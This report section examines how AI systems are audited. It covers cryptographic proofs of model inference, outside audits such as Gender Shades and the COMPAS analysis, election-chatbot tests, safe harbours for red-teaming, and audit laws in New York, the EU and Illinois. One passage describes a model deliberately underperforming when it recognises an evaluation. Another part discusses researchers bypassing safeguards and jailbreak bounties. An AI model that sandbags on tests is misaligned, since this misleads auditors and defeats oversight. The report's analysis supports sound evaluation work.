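| What a proof covers | By default, one token: the model's top choice after a given text | Every token of a reply, including random choices and where the reply stops |

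The two overhead ratios use different baselines, so they don't show that Sable is more efficient. Hiding the weights is also a much harder task. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's calculations, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the weights. An auditor therefore couldn't safely use Sable on a secret model for long. FlashProve's commitment covers roughly 16 million requests and takes about 39 minutes to prepare.

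Solberg points out that FlashProve's default check doesn't verify random sampling, which chatbots commonly use to choose their words, or detect when someone has cut a reply short. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard.

Both systems also prove the behaviour of a simplified version of the model. Ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, in which small rounding differences depend on the hardware and on how many requests it handles at once. FlashProve and Sable replace this with exact whole-number arithmetic. On samples of Wikipedia text, the most likely next token differed from the ordinary model's at 7% to 9% of positions for FlashProve and about 14% for Sable. Unless the developer serves customers the whole-number version, the proof covers a similar model rather than the one they use.

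In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026), an independent researcher, tries to remove this gap by letting providers keep their usual arithmetic and setting a permitted rounding error for each operation. In calibration tests on five models, the method wrongly rejected none of about 3.8 million honest results.

The software could also contain mistakes. Anthropic's team used a program called Lean to check the mathematics of FlashProve's protocol, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. Anthropic has demonstrated the system on Meta's model and calls the work "intermediate progress".

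### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof shows only that one reply came from the committed model, not that other customers get the same model. Proving every reply would multiply a provider's computing bill many times over, but an auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample. If a company secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of its replies, checking 300 random replies would have about a 95% chance of catching it. At Sable's estimated price of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, those checks would cost less than $20. The company has to commit to its replies before it learns which ones the auditor will choose, because otherwise it could use the committed model only for those.

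Proofs also don't stop a model from behaving differently when it recognises a test. If the committed model deliberately does badly on questions about bioweapons, the proof will still confirm that the answers came from that model. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a model's calculation one layer at a time, can hide the weights and the user's prompt from an auditor, but the provider still reads the prompt. The developer can therefore see an auditor's test questions, which it couldn't do in Google's enclave pilot.

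Training data is even harder to verify. A developer can commit to a dataset and later prove that it hasn't changed, but an auditor also needs to know that the developer trained the model on this dataset and nothing else. ZKAudit solved this for small models by proving the training run itself. If proving a training run took 72 times as much computing time as the run, as with FlashProve's proofs of replies, proving a three-month run would take 18 years on the same computing cluster. The real ratio could be higher or lower. For now, an auditor of a frontier model has to connect the data to the weights through training logs, computing records and interviews.

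Someone also has to choose the right question. A developer could truthfully prove that its data contains no exact copy of a novel even though it contains a close paraphrase of every chapter. An auditor who has spent time with the real data is much more likely to think of checking for paraphrases, so proofs and enclaves work best after a small team has explored the material on site. The team can then write precise questions based on what it learned, and outsiders can verify the answers without trusting the team or the developer's calculations.

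## Audits made without the developer's permission

Journalists, academics and nonprofits often audit AI systems without the developer's cooperation, which enclaves and cryptographic proofs require. They use the product as a customer would, or collect public records of what it did, and publish the results without asking for the company's approval. They choose their own questions and pay for the work with grants, donations or a newsroom's budget, but they see very little of what happens inside the company.

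The freedom to publish is a major advantage for outside auditors, whom the company can't dismiss. *Outsider Oversight*, by Raji and colleagues, describes how Google dismissed researchers on its own AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, a technology that later proved critical to its products.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. All three products were on sale, so the tests, run in April and May 2017, required no special access. They did require suitable photographs, because 79.6% and 86.2% of the people in two existing collections had lighter skin, and a product could score well on those collections while often failing on darker faces.

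The researchers therefore built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had many women in parliament, and government websites offered the pictures under permissive licences. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers divided the scale into lighter and darker halves.

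| Error rate | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Any of these products could have looked ready for general use if its maker had advertised only overall accuracy. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the people in the collection but accounted for more than 60% of each product's errors.

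Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether picture quality could explain the difference in error rates, since the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones. They looked at South Africa alone, where the picture quality was consistent and the parliament included people of many skin types. The products still misclassified between 23.8% and 36.0% of darker women, and at most 1.6% of lighter men. The South African sample included only about 64 lighter men, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

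Buolamwini and Gebru could not establish why the products failed, because none of the companies said what data it had trained on. They could only suggest that the data contained too few faces like the ones the software misclassified. An employee with access to the training data could have counted such faces.

### What happened after the companies were named

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and their error rates for darker women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not examined. Amazon's misclassified 31.37% of darker women and Kairos's 22.50%, error rates about as high as those of the original three companies a year earlier.

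The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence that naming a company makes it fix its product. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these photographs in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. Buolamwini and Gebru had also made the photographs available for download, so a company could have tuned its software to them without improving as much on other faces. Only a test on new photographs could have ruled this out.

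Even so, it is unlikely to be a coincidence that three companies reduced the same fault within months of a public report about it. Their speed also suggests that the fault was not especially hard to fix.

The study had effects beyond the three companies. According to Raji and colleagues, the US standards agency NIST had tested face recognition products for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. When it did, it found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

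Outside auditors cannot control how companies use their methods. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition, claimed to be "100% accurate" across demographic groups when tested with a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address the legal complaints about where Clearview had got its pictures.

### COMPAS and the choice of measure

In 2016, ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, without using the product. Its reporters made a public records request for the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, then checked court records to see who was charged with a new crime over the following two years. The vendor, Northpointe, kept its formula secret, but the reporters didn't need it to compare predictions with outcomes.

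Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had given low scores to white defendants more often than to Black defendants.

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. Judges use a score to tell how likely a defendant is to reoffend, so the company argued that a fair score should mean the same thing whatever the defendant's race. COMPAS did fairly well by that standard. About 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants it rated higher risk reoffended.

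Both sets of figures can be right. Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 defendants, and 50 people in group A and 30 in group B will reoffend. A tool flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

- In group A, the tool flags 30 people who will reoffend and 20 who won't. It has wrongly flagged 20 of the 50 harmless people, or 40%.
- In group B, it flags 18 people who will reoffend and 12 who won't. It has wrongly flagged 12 of the 70 harmless people, or 17%.

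The tool is equally reliable for both groups by Northpointe's measure but badly unequal by ProPublica's. Researchers soon proved that the two measures must conflict for any imperfect tool when the groups reoffend at different rates. The recorded rates differed in Broward County, though records of new charges also reflect whom the police choose to arrest.

The two sides disagreed about what fairness requires, so access to the formula would not have settled this argument. But ProPublica had published its data, so Northpointe could respond with its own analysis of the same defendants, and academics could check both analyses. Readers of METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's research could not check its analysis in this way, because the evidence they needed was confidential.

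### Chatbots and the 2026 midterms

Outsiders now apply the same approach to chatbots. In January 2024, Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton gathered about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts to judge how five AI models answered voters' questions. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that most testers rated about half the answers inaccurate. According to PBS, four of the five models answered incorrectly that Nevadans couldn't register to vote in the last weeks before the election.

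A much larger test ran before the November 2026 midterms. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to put common voter questions to seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The firm took the wording from Google's autocomplete suggestions so that the questions resembled what people type. By late October it had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

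Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Gardner, who founded the nonprofit, estimates that a smaller share of answers, 5.9%, could make someone miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

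Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, which lets other companies' software send questions to Claude, and that some of its safeguards may have been inactive there. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface.

The objection is reasonable. The 2024 testers had also used developer interfaces, and they acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that these don't always give the same answers as the chatbots on the web. Developer interfaces are faster, however. At a minute each, collecting 151,872 answers by hand would take one person more than a year of full-time work.

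Another outside test found a difference in the same direction, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, put voting questions to six models in June 2026. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that in English, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 64% of the time. But these researchers also reached both models through developer interfaces, which they warn may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards of the consumer product. GPT-5.5 did well under the same conditions, so using the interface doesn't always lead to poor results. It could still lower Claude's score more if Anthropic relies more on safeguards that only its own app applies.

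The nonprofit's reply would be stronger with numbers. If it had compared 200 answers from each interface and found Claude wrong about a third of the time on both, the 95% margin of error on the difference would have been about nine percentage points. The comparison could easily have missed safeguards that cut the error rate from 33% to 26%. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 1,900 answers from each interface.

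Anthropic could settle the matter more easily than an outsider, because it knows which safeguards run in each version and could put the same questions to both. An outsider has to infer the safeguards from the answers, which can also change from week to week. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) point out in *Inside AI’s election news diet* that a model's training ends well before polling day, so it has to get anything current from web pages that it finds and selects. A test in October therefore measures the model, its search tool and the web at that time.

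Unlike Anthropic, outsiders also can't see how many people receive the wrong answers. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, in which about 0.51% of US conversations on its consumer app were about elections or voting. Multiplying that share by the error rate an outsider measured would not reliably estimate how many voters were misinformed, because real questions differ from test questions and some of those conversations had nothing to do with voting rules.

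Anthropic has begun to share a little of its data on how people use its models. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that data on real use is concentrated in a few laboratories. In a pilot, three outside groups designed their own studies, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the totals. Such studies are useful, but they need Anthropic's agreement.

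Independence from developers doesn't make an auditor neutral. The nonprofit's questions included common attacks on Democratic candidates but, as far as Gardner's summary indicates, no matching set about Republicans. That choice has little bearing on whether Claude gave the right registration deadline, but it would matter a good deal to anyone using the study to judge political bias.

### Terms of service, bans and legal threats

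Most large developers forbid customers to bypass a model's safeguards. Researchers have to do this to test the safeguards, and the company can then close their accounts. In the winter of 2023–24, the film artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned Southen's account, and then the new ones Southen opened to continue the work.

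Even a ban that the company later lifts can ruin a study that depends on asking the same questions every week. Researchers also have a reason to avoid the most sensitive subjects, because an automated filter can't easily distinguish a researcher's question about nerve agents from anyone else's.

So far, most legal threats have come from social media companies. In October 2020, Facebook demanded that researchers at New York University stop collecting the political advertisements that volunteers saw on the platform. It disabled the researchers' accounts in August 2021, citing users' privacy. A freelance journalist without a university's budget for lawyers may drop a project after such a threat.

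US researchers have less reason to fear prosecution than they once did. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, who audited pymetrics under contract, also wanted to test job sites for discrimination by creating fake profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. They challenged the federal law against computer hacking, and in 2020 a judge in Washington held that breaking a consumer website's terms was not in itself a crime under that law. A company can still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract.

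Some products are awkward to test even when nobody objects. Meta offered no developer interface comparable to the others, so de la Fuente and colleagues' analysts opened new accounts, disguised their location and entered every question by hand. They couldn't be sure that Meta's reset command cleared the chatbot's memory between questions.

Legal protection would not give outsiders access to models that a developer has not released, so they can't warn the public before a launch or examine a model that only the company's staff use.

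### Safe harbours and flaw reports

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections against lawsuits and bans. In a legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. In a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for this testing.

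Developers reasonably object that anyone caught asking for a bomb recipe could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting a trusted outside body, such as a university, vet researchers in advance, or giving suspended researchers an independent appeal. Vetting keeps out most impostors but favours people with institutional jobs. Anyone can appeal, but only after a suspension has interrupted their work.

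In 2025, Longpre and a larger group considered what happens after someone finds a problem. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* calls for a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that accept more than conventional security bugs, and a central body to pass reports on to every affected company. The central body would address a problem specific to AI, since a trick that defeats one company's chatbot often works on its competitors' too. A researcher who reports it to one developer may leave millions of other users exposed, and may not know whom else to tell. A shared record of reports would also make it easier to see which ones companies ignored.

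Developers have adopted parts of these proposals:

- OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers in 2024 to cover academic research on model safety, after seeing a draft of the first paper.
- Cohere's rules at that time allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks if the tester disclosed weaknesses responsibly, but made no explicit legal promise.
- OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice in 2025. It commits them not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for their findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules.

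The promise in the code is the broadest of the three, but it is part of a scheme in which the company gives selected evaluators free access. A reporter with an ordinary account can't safely assume it applies.

Rewards for finding flaws can reduce what the public learns. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single method that would make ChatGPT Agent answer ten forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. Participants had to apply and sign an NDA covering their prompts and findings. Secrecy is sensible when a method can extract dangerous biological advice, but it turns an outsider into a second-party auditor. A developer would have much less reason to require secrecy in a scheme that covered political bias or bad medical advice.

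### Whether this work counts as auditing

Under the convention that Raji and colleagues describe, work done without the developer's permission does not count as auditing, even though it has led to lawsuits, congressional hearings and product recalls. *Who Audits the Auditors?* counts only such work as third-party auditing. Buolamwini and Gebru called their study an audit, and Miyazaki and Thompson use the word for tests of answers about elections.

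The convention makes sense if an audit is meant to show that people can rely on a system. Nobody could certify Claude as safe for voters based on answers collected through an interface whose safeguards are in doubt. An outside test that finds no problems is also weak evidence that a system is safe, for the statistical reasons that apply to any black-box test.

But formal access is a poor test of whether something is an audit. The older definition requires evidence and criteria to judge it by, and outsiders can have both. De la Fuente and colleagues wrote out the correct answers from official sources before they graded the chatbots, so a company that disagrees with a grade can cite the relevant state's law. ProPublica had excellent evidence but no agreed criterion of fairness, and an official inspector with the COMPAS formula would have lacked one too.

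Who counts as an "auditor" matters when a law or a company's policy reserves protection or access for auditors. If the term covers only people the developer has admitted, researchers who work without permission have the least protection, even though they are the most likely to lose their accounts.

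## Audits required by law or pledged to governments

A company can't lawfully refuse an audit that a statute requires, although it can close the account of a journalist who is testing its system. Under almost all of the rules in this table, however, the company chooses and pays its own auditor.

| Rule | Tier required | Who picks and pays | Guaranteed access | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
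| New York City's Local Law 144, on hiring tools | Third-party | The employer or the tool's vendor | None | Selection rates and bias ratios |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37, on very large platforms and search engines | Third-party | The platform | Relevant data and premises, and answers to questions | The report without confidential passages; regulators get the full text |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems | First-party | The provider | Does not apply | An entry in an EU database |
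| EU AI Act, some biometric systems | Third-party | The provider, from a list of approved bodies | Documents and datasets, and the model itself as a last resort | A database entry, though not for police and border systems |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Second-party, with exceptions | The developer | Enough to do the evaluation | A summary, where needed to reduce risk |
| EU AI Act, the European Commission's own evaluations | Third-party | The Commission | The model, through an interface or its source code | Nothing automatically |
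| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | None | Does not apply | Does not apply | The developer's own framework and reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Third-party | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | A summary and a redacted report |
| White House accord | Second-party | The company | None by law | Nothing by law; the auditor reports to a board committee |

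### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates what share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest in its category to get an impact ratio. If the tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. The employer must publish the ratios and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

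The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although a rejected candidate might cite the figure in a discrimination suit under other laws. The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The law doesn't require a vendor to give the auditor any data.

The city's rules also narrowed which tools the law covers. A tool is covered if its score is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human's conclusion. An employer whose recruiters look at the score alongside a CV can decide that the law doesn't apply, without having to tell anyone.

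*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested how the law worked from a job seeker's position. Its 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

Outsiders can't tell from these figures how many employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. Wright and colleagues call this result "null compliance". If all 391 used covered tools, at least 95% of them failed to publish an audit where a candidate could find it. If only the 18 used covered tools, every employer complied with that part of the law.

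Nearly all of the audits that researchers found reported ratios above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The tools may have been fair, but an employer that got a bad result could also avoid publishing it by dropping the tool or deciding that the law didn't apply. The published audits therefore probably make the tools in use look fairer than they are.

A companion study, *Auditing Work* by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, who described great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. They also disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

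In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline to complain about such tools, operators failed to direct three quarters of the calls to the right department. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

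Both teams looked at the same companies, so the choice of sample can't explain the difference between 1 and 17. The city missed problems that the Comptroller found, though the Comptroller called them potential violations and a court might reject some. Relying on complaints was a poor plan in any case, because candidates can't complain about a tool they don't know about, and an employer that ignores the law probably hasn't sent the notice that would tell them.

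### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors much stronger rights. Article 37 applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, they must pay for an independent audit of their duties under the act, including the duty to assess and reduce risks from their recommendation algorithms. They must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer its questions.

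The act also restricts the auditor's relationship with the platform. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the 12 months after it. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The auditor gives one of three opinions: positive, positive with comments or negative. If the opinion is negative or includes comments, the platform has a month to adopt a report that explains how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't.

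The platform can cut confidential information from the public version, but it has to send the complete report and its reasons for the cuts to the European Commission and the national regulator. This means an authority that can fine the platform sees the passages that were cut.

The Big Four accounting firms did most of the first audits, which platforms published in late 2024. Earlier that year, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann had warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that traditional auditors would turn algorithm audits into a standard product, with short timetables and subcontracted work, and that the technical methods researchers had developed might not survive. The firms' dominance fits this prediction but doesn't prove that the audits were poor.

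In *Doing Audits Right?*, Sekwenz and colleagues (2025) reviewed how platforms tested and sampled content for their first risk assessments, which auditors must judge. They argue that an audit of such risks should include samples of real content and a legal analysis of that content. An auditor who only checks that a platform has a procedure for removing illegal posts wouldn't learn how many remain.

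The accuracy of these audits is unknown because nobody has repeated a set of them with the same access, the way the engineering colleges did in Gujarat and the Comptroller did in New York. The first fine under the act didn't depend on the audits. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million over its blue check marks, advertising library and researchers' access to its data, in a case opened in December 2023, almost a year before the first audits came out.

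### Self-assessment and outside bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act relies much more on first-party audits. The provider of a high-risk system must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. For most of the high-risk uses the act lists, including hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, the provider does this assessment itself. A hiring tool that needs an independent audit in New York City will therefore need only a self-assessment in the EU, although the EU assessment covers far more than selection rates.

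Biometric systems, such as those that identify people from a distance, are the main exception. A provider that has fully applied official European standards can either assess its system itself or hire an approved outside organisation, called a notified body. If those standards don't exist or the provider hasn't fully applied them, it has to use a notified body. AI in products such as medical devices is assessed under the existing rules for those products, which often require an outside check too.

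A notified body can examine the training data and, if every other reasonable method has failed, the trained model and its parameters. Few auditors have a legal right to see a model's weights. But notified bodies assess particular high-risk systems, so this right doesn't give them a general power to inspect frontier models.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. With the official standards running late, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

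Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, and models already on the market when the rules began have until August 2027 to comply. Developers can show that they comply by following the code of practice. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models should use independent outside evaluators as well as run their own tests.

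A developer that follows the code can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The second exception is practical because qualified evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help train more. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025.

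The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access to the model through an interface or to its source code. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer neither picks nor pays these evaluators, so in principle this is the most independent audit in the table. But it is an investigative power, and the act doesn't require the Commission to use it on every model or every year.

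### Illinois

Before July 2026, no American state required audits of frontier developers. California's SB 53 requires them to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and New York's RAISE Act is similar. Neither law requires an independent audit, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Advocates had pushed for an audit requirement in both states, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, but the provision didn't make it into either law. SB 53 does require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but this is much weaker than requiring an audit.

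Illinois went further with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

The auditor must be competent and have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither can have a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares would obviously count, but it is less clear whether a $1 billion partnership, like Accenture's with Anthropic, would disqualify a consultancy. The Digital Services Act deals with this more directly by banning the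 auditor from providing related services for a year before and after the audit.

The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer can make the auditor read them on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. Authors' lawyers inspected OpenAI's training data under similar conditions. An auditor who can't take copies away will, like those lawyers, find it hard to defend a disputed conclusion later.

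The report must cover whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations, and the quality of the developer's internal controls, including how much authority the responsible managers have. It also names the auditors, describes their methods and conflicts of interest, and includes the lead auditor's signature. Few published AI audits contain all of this.

However, the auditor mainly checks whether the company wrote, published and followed its own framework. The act lists ten subjects the framework must cover but lets developers set their own thresholds for danger. Suppose one company promises to delay any model that gives a novice significant help with a biological weapon, and another promises only to "consider appropriate measures". If both release such a model on schedule, the auditor would have to report a deviation at the first company but might find none at the second.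 Developers therefore have a reason to make their frameworks vaguer before 2028.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe each type of redaction and justify it as far as those concerns allow. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If they ask for access to the report, the developer can make the same redactions.

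Nobody in government automatically sees what the company removed from the audit report, which is a serious weakness compared with the European rules. The act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to obtain some. The attorney general might obtain one during an investigation, but would first need a reason to investigate, and that reason could be in the redacted part.

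Only the attorney general can enforce the act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Brundage and colleagues expect one audit at their second assurance level to cost about the same amount, so the fine alone wouldn't make it worthwhile for a developer to pay for a thorough audit.

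According to WSGR Data Advisor, the audit requirement makes the Illinois act more exposed to a federal challenge than the California and New York laws. The act lets a developer follow a federal standard instead, but only if that standard includes comparable risk assessments and independent audits. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the public may not see a first report until well into 2028 or later.

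### Licensing the auditors

Other states have begun by regulating auditors. California passed two laws in September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards and start work on selecting and regulating independent verification organisations (IVOs) by 1 January 2028, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). IVOs are private bodies with recognised expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it to offer or conduct an AI audit, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is an advocacy group that testified at hearings on both measures.

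Neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit. A register could still help a company or a court tell a qualified auditor from a consultant who only claims to be one. But if the state defines an audit broadly, the register could stop unregistered journalists and academics from doing work like *Gender Shades*.

Under an earlier version of SB 813, if someone sued over an injury caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The legislature removed this presumption before passing the bill. Fathom, a nonprofit that says it devised the IVO model, has promoted this kind of legal protection in exchange for certification in several states, as Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes.

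The reward would have given developers a reason to volunteer for scrutiny, and SB 813 now gives them no such reason. It would also have made a certificate so valuable in court that companies would have wanted the most lenient body that could grant one. An injured person would have had to overcome a certificate that the defendant had paid for. The state would have needed an inspector to keep the certifiers honest, as the PCAOB is meant to do for accountants.

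Other proposals are less advanced:

- Virginia's legislature ordered a study of whether the state needs IVOs, what they would cost and whether a state agency could license them. Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* set a deadline of 1 November 2026 for the recommendations, and the Transparency Coalition expects them to lead to a bill in early 2027.
- In New York, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), introduced on 29 July, would add third-party verification to the state's rules for frontier developers.
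- Two California bills on children's safety would require independent audits of companion chatbots. Each had passed one chamber by August, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).
- In Congress, a discussion draft from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), includes a subtitle on independent verification. Fathom supports it in an opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, and says that it builds on the IVO model.

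### The White House accord

The federal government has so far preferred a promise. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

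1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives reports from both the internal and the outside auditors.

The first two layers resemble the Three Lines Model that Schuett recommended to AI developers. The board committee could also be valuable, because an outside auditor can report to it instead of to the managers whose work is under review. The outside audit is second-party by this report's definitions, since the company agrees to it voluntarily and can withdraw.

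Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties, though it leaves open putting the measures into law later. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were already "accepting responsibility" for safety.

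The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, attended in its place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates:

| Date | What each company has agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
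| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for its own controls, and try to have a committee of independent directors check whether it is keeping its promises |

As Stan points out, the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for finishing an audit. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and honour the pledge even if the auditor never completes a report. The companies will also hire auditors a month before having to settle the standards, so an auditor may agree to a scope and a fee without knowing what it has to check.

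It isn't even clear what the auditors will do. In September, the outside auditor was to assess whether a company's controls worked. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes hiring one "to monitor model safety". An accounting firm could do much of the work of assessing controls by sampling records and interviewing staff. Monitoring model safety would require people who can test frontier models and have access to each new model as the company develops it.

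### Objections to the accord and to outside audits

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited assessments of AI systems. In the *Fortune* article *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), Desai objects that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a rigorous evaluator with a broad mandate, another could hire the firm that designed its controls, and both would have kept the promise. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent reviews of the auditors' work.

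Schellman would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms, and such rules could exclude small research groups that understand frontier models better. But Desai describes the gap accurately, and the case of Enron's auditor shows why it matters. Desai also concedes that assurance firms need technical evaluators who understand how models behave.

Other objections concern what auditors can achieve once they are inside a company. In September, Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in frontier companies to verify a slowdown in AI development. Krywko asked several researchers about the idea for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless to them as none. Illinois guarantees auditors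 access to "materials" but doesn't expressly mention interviews, whereas the Digital Services Act obliges platforms to answer questions.

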